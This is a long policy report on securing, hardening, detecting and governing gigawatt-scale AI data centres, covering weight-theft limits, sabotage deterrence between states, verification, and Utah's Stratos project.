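Large clusters need a lot of hands-on work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty chips and chip memory stopped the run about four times a day. At that rate, a 1 GW site with 460,000 chips would have more than 100 such faults a day. Restarting a chip fixes some of them, but pairs of security-cleared technicians would still enter and leave the site throughout the day, and every replacement part would need an inspection.

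Those parts also travel a long way. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before anyone installs them. The truck journey and weeks in a storage yard give attackers more chances, though the factory is probably a better place to tamper with many machines at once. The owner also has to guard spare parts as carefully as the chips in use.

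Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out the best foreign intelligence services, and think the government may have to help. American law does not require background checks or security clearances for everyone who works in an AI data centre.

### How fast could the weights leave?

An employee can memorise an important idea about how to train a model, but the weights of a trillion-weight model take up 2 terabytes, so a thief has to carry them out on a device or send them over a line. The draft SL5 standard therefore puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. The limit would work even if the thief controlled every computer in that part.

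The table compares the time needed to send the weights with how much text the same line could carry to users.

| Outgoing limit per second | Time to send 2 terabytes | Text it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 22 gigabits | 12 minutes | 460 million words a second |
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 21 million words a second |
| 10 megabits | 19 days | 210,000 words a second |
| 1 megabit | 6 months | 21,000 words a second |

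The first row shows the full text output of the 1 GW site described earlier. A campus that serves the public at that scale needs a connection fast enough for someone to copy out its most valuable file, the model, in minutes. A limit of 1 megabit per second would give defenders months to notice a theft and would still be enough for a government department, but not for a popular chatbot. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could shrink the file to about a quarter of its size, which would cut all these times to about a quarter.

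RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to normal work. Both groups could be right about different sites. A training site can send out very little data for long periods, so it can accept a tight limit if its backups stay inside or leave on encrypted drives. Being remote adds nothing to this protection, since an owner could put the same limit on a building in the middle of Chicago.

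The draft standard also lets researchers work from offices in cities such as San Francisco, but only if those offices meet the same rules as the data centre. Otherwise a thief could bypass the guarded campus by going through an ordinary office.

### Roofs, spacing and burial

An owner can protect the buildings with thick concrete roofs, which would stop small drones and falling debris but not a heavy missile. If the buildings of a 1 GW campus cover 300,000 square metres and strengthening them costs $1,500 per square metre, the total is $450 million, or 1.5 percent of the $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates for such a campus. The roofs would not protect cooling units or turbines, which need open air.

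Spacing the buildings out keeps one fire or explosion from damaging several at once. Cheap land makes this easier at a remote site. Each extra kilometre of fibre between buildings delays signals by only five millionths of a second. Spacing is less useful against an attacker with enough accurate weapons to hit every building, and it gives guards more ground to patrol.

Building underground protects the chips best, but Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that it is impractical for the largest projects. They estimate that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. They do not show how they arrived at these figures.

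Existing underground data centres suggest that building below ground can be much quicker than that. The Norwegian company Green Mountain opened one in a former NATO ammunition store in 2013, and Lefdal opened another in a disused Norwegian mine in 2017. Both reused existing underground space. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had new tunnels dug in a hillside in Guizhou and opened the first phase in 2018, about a year after work began. But all these sites opened with far less than a gigawatt, and none was designed to survive the heaviest modern weapons.

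A rough calculation shows how much digging a larger site would need. Suppose that each of the 6,400 Blackwell racks in a 1 GW campus takes up 20 square metres, including aisles and electrical equipment, in halls 6 metres high. The volume is

6,400 × 20 × 6 = 768,000 cubic metres.

Builders in Gjøvik, Norway, removed about 140,000 cubic metres of rock in nine months for an ice hockey hall at the 1994 Winter Olympics. The data centre would require removing five and a half times as much, which several crews working at once might do in a year or two. If an ordinary campus takes two years to build, digging first would multiply the total time by perhaps one and a half to two. Very deep halls or poor rock would take longer, and permafrost would be a poor place to dig. A deep, heavily protected site could therefore possibly take three to five times as long as an ordinary campus, but that range looks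 too high as a general rule.

The cost estimate is also hard to interpret because 10 GW of AI computing would cost about $300 billion above ground. For a smaller site, the price the bunker builder quoted after the Gulf strikes would add less than 7 percent to the cost.

Delay is a stronger argument than cost against building a large AI site underground. If the power capacity of the world's largest AI site kept doubling every ten months, a cavern planned to hold the largest site but finished four years late would open with about 1/28 of the record capacity by then. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that enlarging it afterwards would be extremely difficult. The gas plant and coolers would also have to stay on the surface, exposed to attack. Burial makes more sense for a small site that runs essential military or emergency services and stores enough fuel to last for some time.

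### Spreading the work over several sites

Splitting a campus limits what one attack can destroy, but it also multiplies the copies of any secret weights. Suppose that each site has a 1 percent chance of losing them to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. With five sites the chance that at least one loses them is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 percent.

The owner would also need five guard forces, and would find it harder to fill them with people it trusted.

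The draft SL5 standard may also rule out training one model at several sites. It keeps each protected group of computers that holds the weights inside a single facility, and any transfer too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and speculate that sites might exchange results by courier once a day during some kinds of training.

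If each training step takes ten seconds, a daily exchange leaves 8,640 steps between exchanges, 17 times as many as DiLoCo used on much smaller models. The standard is only a draft, and it asks for evidence that encrypted long-distance lines could be safe enough. Until someone provides that evidence, a company that follows the draft would have to do most of its training at one large site, the arrangement that is easiest to disrupt with a single attack.

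## Would rival states sabotage each other's largest AI sites?

A rival state could find and damage a gigawatt AI site, and covert sabotage is plausible. An open attack outside a war is much less likely, because the victim might retaliate and the attacker could not be sure what the site was doing. The threat of sabotage is even less likely to stop a country from racing ahead in AI.

### The argument for deterrence

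Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends city avoidance, think the threat could keep the great powers in check. Their argument has four steps:

1. A country that alone had *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. Building superintelligence takes very large data centres, which rivals can watch.
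3. Rivals can disable these projects.
4. Rivals will therefore threaten to do so, and a country that expects sabotage will not try to race ahead.

They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with espionage and, if the project continued, move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI sites and finally attacks on other targets.

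Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from Cold War deterrence in an important way. In the Cold War, neither side attacked first because each could hit back after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM the threat is to attack first. Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

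### Silos without missiles

Building AI data centres in remote areas would make MAIM's threat of sabotage easier to believe. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* recommends remote siting to anyone who favours MAIM, because a rival could then sabotage a site with fewer deaths and less risk of a wider war. If the site ran on its own gas plant with no grid link, a rival could also disable its power without blacking out a city.

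AI data centres differ from missile silos in how well they are protected. A silo is underground, has walls that can withstand a near miss, and holds a missile that can be launched in retaliation. An AI data centre has none of these defences, and MAIM's supporters want countries to avoid adding them on a scale that would alarm rivals.

Building a data centre far from cities would reduce the deaths from an attack, which could make a rival government more willing to attack it. As an invented example, suppose a government rates being dominated as a loss of 100 points and gives its rival a 40 percent chance of achieving dominance. Sabotage that halved this chance would be worth 20 points. If attacking a site near a city had a 10 percent chance of starting a war with a loss of 300 points, the expected loss would be 30 points and the government would hold back. If moving the site to an empty region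 cut the risk of war to 5 percent, the expected loss would fall to 15 points and the attack would look worthwhile. A supporter of deterrence might therefore favour a remote location because it makes the threat of sabotage more credible, while the site's owner might worry about it for the same reason.

Few owners have followed the advice so far, since most of the largest American sites are close to a city.

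### What would trigger an attack?

AI improves in small steps, with no single event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw the line if the United States advanced gradually. Strategists call this kind of advance salami slicing, in which no single step is big enough to justify a war.

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at *intelligence recursion*, when thousands of AIs develop their successors with no human researchers involved. He and Khoja cite projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder has called for an international halt to advanced AI development, published a critique called *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that this line comes dangerously late, because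 recursion might run too fast for anyone to respond. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, with no obvious point at which research becomes fully automated.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has taken down the grid. But a blackout is obvious even without an agreed threshold, whereas a company whose AIs do 80 percent of the research may look the same from outside as one whose AIs do all of it.

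Spies would have to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI work. Satellites can show how big a site is, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers, train a model or design a successor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or they might miss a new algorithm that made huge stockpiles unnecessary. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built with much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

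Even rare false alarms add up. If an intelligence agency watches 20 large sites, and each year has a 2 percent chance of mistaking the ordinary work at any one of them for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include inspections and regular talks to improve intelligence. They are right about the race, but a false alarm is more dangerous if a government has promised to attack on suspicion. MIRI considers the inspection proposal circular because a country would have to gain access by threatening projects that it couldn't identify until it had access.

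MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because outsiders can see both. Under that rule, Wonder Valley could cross the line as soon as its chips arrived, whatever its owner did with them.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading developers depend on fragile supply chains and on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Both could be right, because they consider attacks with different aims. Delaying one company's next model might require attacks on only a few sites, but stopping all advanced AI work in the United States would require attacks on many, since the five largest sites hold only about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

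The number of targets will grow if companies spread their training over more sites. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that states might agree to keep their computing concentrated so that it stays vulnerable. A country that thought it was ahead would probably be reluctant to agree.

The owner of a damaged site can also rebuild it or move the work, so MIRI expects sabotage to cause delay and little more. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The essay also reports that in war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. A few games are weak evidence, but their results are consistent with the Stuxnet case.

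Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful, because the country racing ahead would have to spend money on protection and mild sabotage would warn it of worse to come. How useful a delay is depends on the size of the lead. The record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, so a developer that stood still for a year would fall behind it by a factor of 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, and a year's standstill would more than wipe out that lead. But a developer with other large sites would still make progress during the delay.

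An attack on the chips would also do less damage if a copy of the weights survives elsewhere, because it would interrupt work on the next model but leave the current one intact. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could steal the weights and keep up without attacking anything. The commenter accepts this and counts theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that definition, ordinary espionage would count as MAIM. Delaney points out that stolen weights would help China less than the United States, because China has far fewer chips to run them on.

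### Would the victim hit back?

Wildeford and Delaney see retaliation as the biggest problem. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on American soil would be even riskier. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts first, but this does not address the critics' worry that the victim will retaliate. The two also expect governments to come to see sabotage of a superintelligence project as self-defence. The attacker might see it that way, but the victim has little reason to. The escalation ladder is a better answer, because a state can use small covert acts to warn a rival without forcing it to respond in public. Stuxnet did not start a war, though Iran had no nuclear weapons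 to retaliate with.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives

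0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25 percent.

He calls this 25 percent the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second step already includes that delay, so his figures put the chance of the delay at 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can think sabotage fairly likely and still doubt that it would end the race.

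### Exposed or protected?

Some RAND researchers now propose protecting AI sites instead of threatening the other side's. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a moment when it must attack or lose. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making the AI industry more resilient over limiting the pace of progress.

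Others expect sabotage to become routine. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how two countries in an AI arms race would each try to build up their own chips, electricity, water and skilled workers while degrading the other's. Its model is a diagram of causes and effects with no numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such attacks are. The paper cites Iran's drone strikes as a real example. The strikes are good evidence that states will attack data centres, but Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop Amazon from building superintelligence, so they are poor evidence that states would attack for MAIM's reasons.

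An owner can't follow both MAIM and Mazarr's plan, because MAIM works best if large sites stay visible and exposed, while Mazarr would hide and protect them. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not pursue level 5 cybersecurity, because a rival that can watch and disrupt a project over the network has less need to bomb it. But without that security, any other state with equally good hackers could also steal the project's model weights.

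### Could anyone hide a gigawatt?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by satellite. The table adapts the paper's findings and adds a last row for a site like those in this report. Sizes are in H100 equivalents, each drawing about one kilowatt.

| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | What it could pass for |
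|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hotel, hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very little, for so small a building |
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | Rows of large coolers, beside a power station | A very large factory or power station |

Satellites can reportedly find sites above about 10 MW reliably. The evidence for this threshold is mainly one test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The sample was small, and nobody was trying to hide the data centres in it. Intelligence agencies may do better than the software did.

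A 1 GW site is a hundred times over the limit, and its own power plant makes it more conspicuous. With a heat rate of 7 million Btu per MWh, the plant burns fuel at a rate of

7 ÷ 3.41 = 2.05 GW,

and nearly all that energy ends up as heat at the site. The heat leaves through exhaust stacks and coolers, which infrared cameras can pick out, especially against snow. The sharpest commercial heat-sensing satellite can distinguish objects 3.5 metres apart, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

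A government could pass the site off as an ordinary power station, but the absence of power lines leading away from it would look odd. The site would also need a cleared route for a pipeline carrying 160 million cubic feet of gas a day. Only a few manufacturers make large turbines, and their order books would be another clue. If the site were off the grid, no electricity company would have a record of its huge, steady demand, but the gas supplier would have a similar record.

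Chip sales are less conclusive. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At a kilowatt each, a million chips would fill a 1 GW site. The unaccounted-for chips are much more likely to be scattered among small owners, but sales records alone cannot rule out one large hidden site.

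Putting the site under the sea would hide it from cameras. Teague and colleagues studied a hypothetical underwater cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 150 to 200 MW. It would need 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, and in most coastal waters the current would disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it. A one-gigawatt cluster would need about 500 pods. Training clusters need constant repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Monitors could track those ships and the shipyards that built the pods, so the project would be most likely to be discovered during construction.

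According to the same study, an underground site, or one inside an ordinary industrial building, is easier to hide. Builders can disguise digging as mining, and technicians can reach the chips. But burying a gigawatt site would not hide its coolers and gas plant, which have to stay on the surface.

A government that wanted secrecy would do better to avoid gigawatt sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a training run on 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each, and argues that a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than using one site. Each site would draw about 5 MW, half the power of the smallest sites that satellites reliably detect. Improving chips would also let small sites do more. If compute per watt doubles every 23 months, as it has at the largest sites, a 10 MW building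 could do about four times as much work four years from now.

Rivals therefore have the best view of sites whose owners are not hiding them. This weakens MAIM's second step, since a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to build the smaller sites that satellites miss.

### From satellites to inspectors

Countries that agreed to limit AI could use the same visibility for inspections. Scher and Thiergart set out ways to check compliance with such an agreement and estimated how long each would take to develop.

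| Method | How it works | Time needed, as of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owners declare how many chips they have and where | Under 1 year |
| Inspections | Inspectors count a sample of chips, and cameras show whether any leave | Available at once, if the host country allows access |
| Activity monitoring | Instruments use power draw and data traffic to tell training from other work | Under 2 years |
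| Added security processor | A second processor in a tamper-proof case confirms where the chip is and can check what it does | 1 to 3 years |
| New secure chips | The AI chip itself does these checks | 2 to 5 years, including replacing older chips |

The location check relies on the speed of signals. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 km away, because a signal in fibre could not go farther and return in that time. Timing replies to several servers can narrow down the area. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another chip answer in its place.

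These estimates are two years old, but in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the proposals as unfinished. Inspections would be possible with existing technology if governments were willing to let foreigners in.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. One method is to keep accounts. The owner records every job, inspectors rerun a sample to see whether the records are true, and the owner shows that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run. At a gigawatt site the accounts would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that 1 percent of its 460,000 chips, or 4,600, escaped checking for a year, and that each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so they would perform

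4,600 × 31.5 million × 10¹⁵ = 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Proposed agreements would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The unchecked 1 percent would be enough for about 140 runs at the lowest limit, or a seventh of a run at the highest.

On-site gas power would give inspectors an independent check on the computing jobs an owner declares. They could meter the pipeline, work out how much electricity the gas could generate and compare that with what the declared jobs would need. A meter could reveal a large hidden workload but would miss one using 1 percent of the site's power, because the plant's efficiency varies by more than that with the weather.

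Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips and there are tens of thousands of data centres. They think searching might be enough if an agreement covered only sites with more than about 50,000 chips. A 1 GW site has about nine times that many, so inspectors would have little trouble finding it. Getting inside could be harder, because staff at a site that follows the draft SL5 standard would treat every visitor as a possible spy. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where a government would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

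## What part do governments play in getting these sites built?

American governments mostly leave AI data centres in private ownership and help companies build them by cutting taxes, shortening reviews and offering land. In Utah, a state agency that exists to support the military approved the Stratos project, although no military customer has publicly signed up for it. Some people want the federal government to lead its own AI project, but so far it has not.

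### From tax breaks to direct control

The table lists the kinds of government involvement from weakest to strongest.

| Involvement | Current example | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and tax relief | Utah's tax reduction for Creekstone Energy | Very little beyond the conditions for the relief |
| Faster permits | The federal permitting law of December 2026 | The conditions in each permit |
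| Public or military land | Air Force sites for lease in Alaska | The terms of the lease |
| Buying computing | The Pentagon's cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | The services it pays for |
| Direct control | The National Security Agency's data centre in Bluffdale, Utah | The whole site |

Utah gave Creekstone a tax reduction for a data centre in rural Millard County. In return, the company plans to invest $17 billion over 20 years and create 106 well-paid jobs, according to Clarke, in *Creekstone Energy, LLC Commits $17 Billion to Millard County Data Center Project*. At about $160 million per job, employment is a poor reason to want such a project. Tax revenue is a better one. The state is giving up some of that revenue, but only after Creekstone has done what it promised.

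A government could help a developer more by buying computing than by cutting its taxes, because a long government contract would provide the tenant that lenders want. The Pentagon's cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, doesn't provide a tenant for a new remote site, because the four companies that hold it can supply the service from data centres they already have.

### How Utah approved Stratos

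The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) is a Utah state agency that supports military bases and promotes economic development. It has interpreted that purpose broadly before, as in its ski resort project at Deer Valley, which News From The States reports is meant to provide recreation for the military.

The board of Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) approved the Stratos project area on April 24, 2026. KPCW's *MIDA, ‘Shark Tank’ Kevin O’Leary announce new data center project area* (2026) describes 40,000 acres of private land in Box Elder County, 1,200 acres of military and state land, and part of a military test range. The development agreement allowed for about 3 GW in the first phase and 9 GW in total, but MIDA's press release, which Utah Business published, gave a figure of 7.5 GW.

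The site's main attraction is the Ruby pipeline, which carries gas from Wyoming to Oregon and crosses the county. It can move about 1.5 billion cubic feet a day. At the heat rate used for Project Jupiter, the full campus would need

9 × 0.16 = 1.4 billion cubic feet a day,

or nearly everything the pipeline can carry. The pipeline has other customers, so a 9 GW campus would probably need a second source of gas or a lot of power from something else. A first phase of 1.5 GW, the developer's current plan, would need only about a sixth of the pipeline's capacity.

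The county had little time to consider the project. Carlisle (2026) reported in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* that a MIDA employee emailed the three county commissioners on March 26, and that they met twice about the project before the public heard of it. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the commissioners received the details at the "last hour" and hired an outside law firm to help them negotiate. At a county commission meeting on April 22, one rancher said she had been told to keep the plans quiet, KPCW reported. The commissioners consented to the project area on May 4, ten days after MIDA's vote.

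With MIDA's approval, its land-use rules replace the county's inside the project area, and the project needs no county zoning approval, according to Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption*. MIDA can also levy taxes there. Its rules for Stratos allow data centre buildings up to 120 feet high, and it can take violators to court. The county keeps the rights it negotiated in its agreement with MIDA, and county staff will hold most of the seats on a committee that reviews the designs.

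Commissioner Lee Perry says the county had little power to block Stratos because it had no rules for data centres and had never zoned much of the land. His commission approved the project, so he has a reason to say this. If he is right, MIDA displaced fewer existing rules than its critics suggest, and its approval mattered more because it protected Stratos from rules the county might write later. Still, the commissioners could have withheld their consent, and the developer would probably have lost MIDA's tax terms.

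### Who gets the tax money?

The draft development agreement in the April board papers of MIDA (2026) gives the developer 80 percent of the property tax on the computing buildings. The developer can borrow against this revenue but must spend it on public infrastructure, which can include roads and pipes that mainly serve the campus. MIDA receives the other 20 percent, passes part of it to the state and spends the rest on military purposes.

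The equipment may be exempt from property tax, according to Byron in *Table for 1%, Your Permit Is Ready*, a newsletter critical of the project. That could be worth more than the 80 percent refund. If a 1 GW campus has $5 billion of land and buildings and $25 billion of equipment, and the tax rate is 1 percent, the developer would get back $40 million of the $50 million annual tax on the land and buildings. Exempting the equipment would save its owner $250 million in the first year, and less in later years as the chips lost value.

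The county gets most of its money from a tax on the energy the campus uses. The rate starts at 0.5 percent, and the legal maximum is 6 percent, according to Byron. MIDA must raise the rate if the county would otherwise receive less than the agreed minimum. State officials expect the county to receive $30 million a year from the first phase and up to $108 million at full size. The table shows the tax rate needed to produce those sums, assuming they came entirely from the energy tax, the campus ran all year and its electricity was worth $40 per MWh.

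| Campus | Value of electricity per year | Tax at 0.5% | Expected county income | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | $526 million | $2.6 million | $30 million | 5.7% |
| 3 GW | $1,051 million | $5.3 million | $30 million | 2.9% |
| 9 GW | $3,154 million | $15.8 million | $108 million | 3.4% |

The $30 million estimate dates from when the first phase was 3 GW. The developer has since halved that phase, so the county could get the same income only if MIDA charged almost the maximum rate. The developer has also promised $16.2 million in advance for police, fire and other services.

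The draft would also make it hard for MIDA to withdraw. If the developer broke the agreement, MIDA could sue to make it comply but could not end the agreement or claim damages. The developer would face the same limits. This would protect lenders, but it could leave the land committed to the project for years if O'Leary never found a tenant.

### Does Stratos serve national security?

O'Leary has worn a "Utah National Security" cap in television interviews, according to KUER's *Why ‘Utah National Security’ is a big data center talking point*. The state offers slightly better evidence of a link to national security. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* says the undersecretary of the Air Force asked MIDA to find places for independent energy and computing power. It argues that defence operations need energy resilience, computing power and data storage.

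Hill Air Force Base, the main military base in northern Utah, also supports the project. Its director of staff, Michael Moore, called Stratos "a meaningful step" in strengthening infrastructure for national defence. But he made the statement for MIDA's press release and did not promise that the base would buy computing or electricity.

These statements show that some military officials want more computing and welcome the project, but not that the Air Force needs 9 GW in Hansel Valley. No defence customer has announced a contract, and neither the governor's office nor the press release specifies how much of the campus the military would use.

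The military would probably use only a small part of the Stratos campus. The National Security Agency designed its Bluffdale data centre for about 65 MW. The reduced first phase of Stratos would have 23 times as much power, and the full campus nearly 140 times as much. Military demand for AI may grow quickly, but Stratos would still need commercial tenants to fill it.

The 1,200 acres of military land make up only about 3 percent of the project area, and Byron argues that they were included to qualify the other 40,000 acres for MIDA's powers. The draft agreement does give the military one definite benefit, because part of MIDA's 20 percent share of the property tax would help pay for military projects. Tax from another kind of development, such as a shopping centre, would do the same.

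In the terms used earlier, Stratos has a weak capability claim until it has chips, and no dependence or secrets claim. The state could have tested the capability claim by making the project's tax terms depend on a signed defence contract or a guaranteed share of the computing. Instead, it granted special treatment at the start, when the developer had the strongest incentive to call the project a security asset and faced the least demand for proof.

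### Lawsuits, lost elections and a county ban

After a quick backlash, O'Leary agreed in early June to halve the project's footprint and admitted he had done a "poor job" of introducing it (Sandor, 2026, *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint*). The cut mattered less than it sounds because the governor's office had already said that most of the 40,000 acres would stay undeveloped. If 1 GW of computing needs about 75 acres of buildings, 9 GW needs fewer than 700, which would fit easily on the remaining 20,000. The new 1.5 GW limit on the first phase is a more useful restriction, but the developer still talks of 9 GW in the long run.

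The following day, Fox 13 reported that the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents had sued the officials who approved the project (Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*). Other opponents wanted a referendum on the county's two resolutions, but the county refused to put them on the November ballot. The resulting lawsuit depends on whether state law made the county's consent "irrevocable", and on whether the commissioners were making law, which voters can overturn, or taking an "administrative" decision, which they can't (Banta (2026), in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*).

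Box Elder County and O'Leary Digital asked the court in August to dismiss the referendum case (KSL's *O'Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss*). Three lawsuits were still pending at the start of October (KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*). O'Leary Digital's chief executive, Paul Palandjian, denied that the project was on hold and said its engineers were designing the gas supply and power plant.

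He also said that the finished campus would consume less than 900,000 gallons of water a day. The governor's office compared the campus's continuing water needs to those of a large office complex, but 900,000 gallons a day would supply an office of 60,000 people at 15 gallons each. The campus may still use less water than the ranches it replaces, as the state claims, but state water engineers have to check that. The developer withdrew its first water application in May and planned to file a new one in October.

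Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost their Republican primaries in June, and KSL reports that Stratos contributed to their defeats. Stuart Adams, who led both the state senate and MIDA's board, also lost his seat. In August Governor Spencer Cox, who had welcomed the project in May, said the approval process was "not good" and asked for changes to MIDA, including a bigger role for his office (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Box Elder data center process was 'not good,' Gov. Cox says*, 2026). The speaker of the Utah House, Mike Schultz, wants to stop MIDA from deciding on new data centres at all, according to KSL's *A 'huge mistake'*.

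On December 2 Box Elder County's commissioners unanimously banned large data centres outside the county's towns and cities. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that new data centres there must use less than 10 MW of power and less than 10 acre-feet (about 3.3 million gallons) of water a year. The commissioners also zoned the previously unzoned land, so future developers must go through the planning commission.

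The ban exempts Stratos, which at 7.5 GW would use 750 times the power limit and about 100 times the water limit. (KSL mistakenly gives its power as 7.5 megawatts, which would be under the limit.) Stratos has therefore made it much harder to build another data centre in the county. Its own approval stands unless a court overturns it, but it still needs state permits for air and water.

Opposition like this is no longer unusual. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports polling in which 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Developers can face opposition even where they have few neighbours. Hansel Valley is almost empty, but the project there still contributed to two commissioners' defeats.

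### Federal land

The federal government can offer its own land, where counties have much less say. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the departments of Defense and Energy to find land for private AI data centres. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land. His order also offers faster federal reviews for data centre projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 MW of demand, and for the gas turbines and pipelines that supply them.

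The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had earlier set a target of having data centres running on its land by the end of 2027. The sites' advantages over undeveloped land include guards and long experience with secret work. Paducah's old uranium plant could draw about 3 GW, so the area once had power lines for a very large site, but a data centre there today would have to find its own power supply.

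The armed forces are offering land too. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres at five bases in the lower 48 states, and the Army has offered land at bases including Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A developer pays rent in cash or in services for the base. The lease does not by itself reserve any computing capacity for the military.

In April 2026 the Air Force also offered land for data centres at three bases in Alaska, DeMarban reports in *The military wants to host data centers in Alaska*. The land includes five sites of about 60 to 200 acres at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson in Anchorage, and the other two bases are Clear Space Force Station and Eielson Air Force Base near Fairbanks. Anchorage had just adopted rules for data centres, but they probably don't apply at Elmendorf-Richardson, which is outside the city's jurisdiction.

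Developers who build on this Air Force land have to arrange their own electricity and water, and both local utilities told DeMarban they could not supply a large data centre. Gas from Cook Inlet, near Anchorage, is running out. It once provided about 30 percent of the Fairbanks utility's fuel and now provides less than 1 percent. The North Slope has plenty of gas, but no pipeline brings it south.

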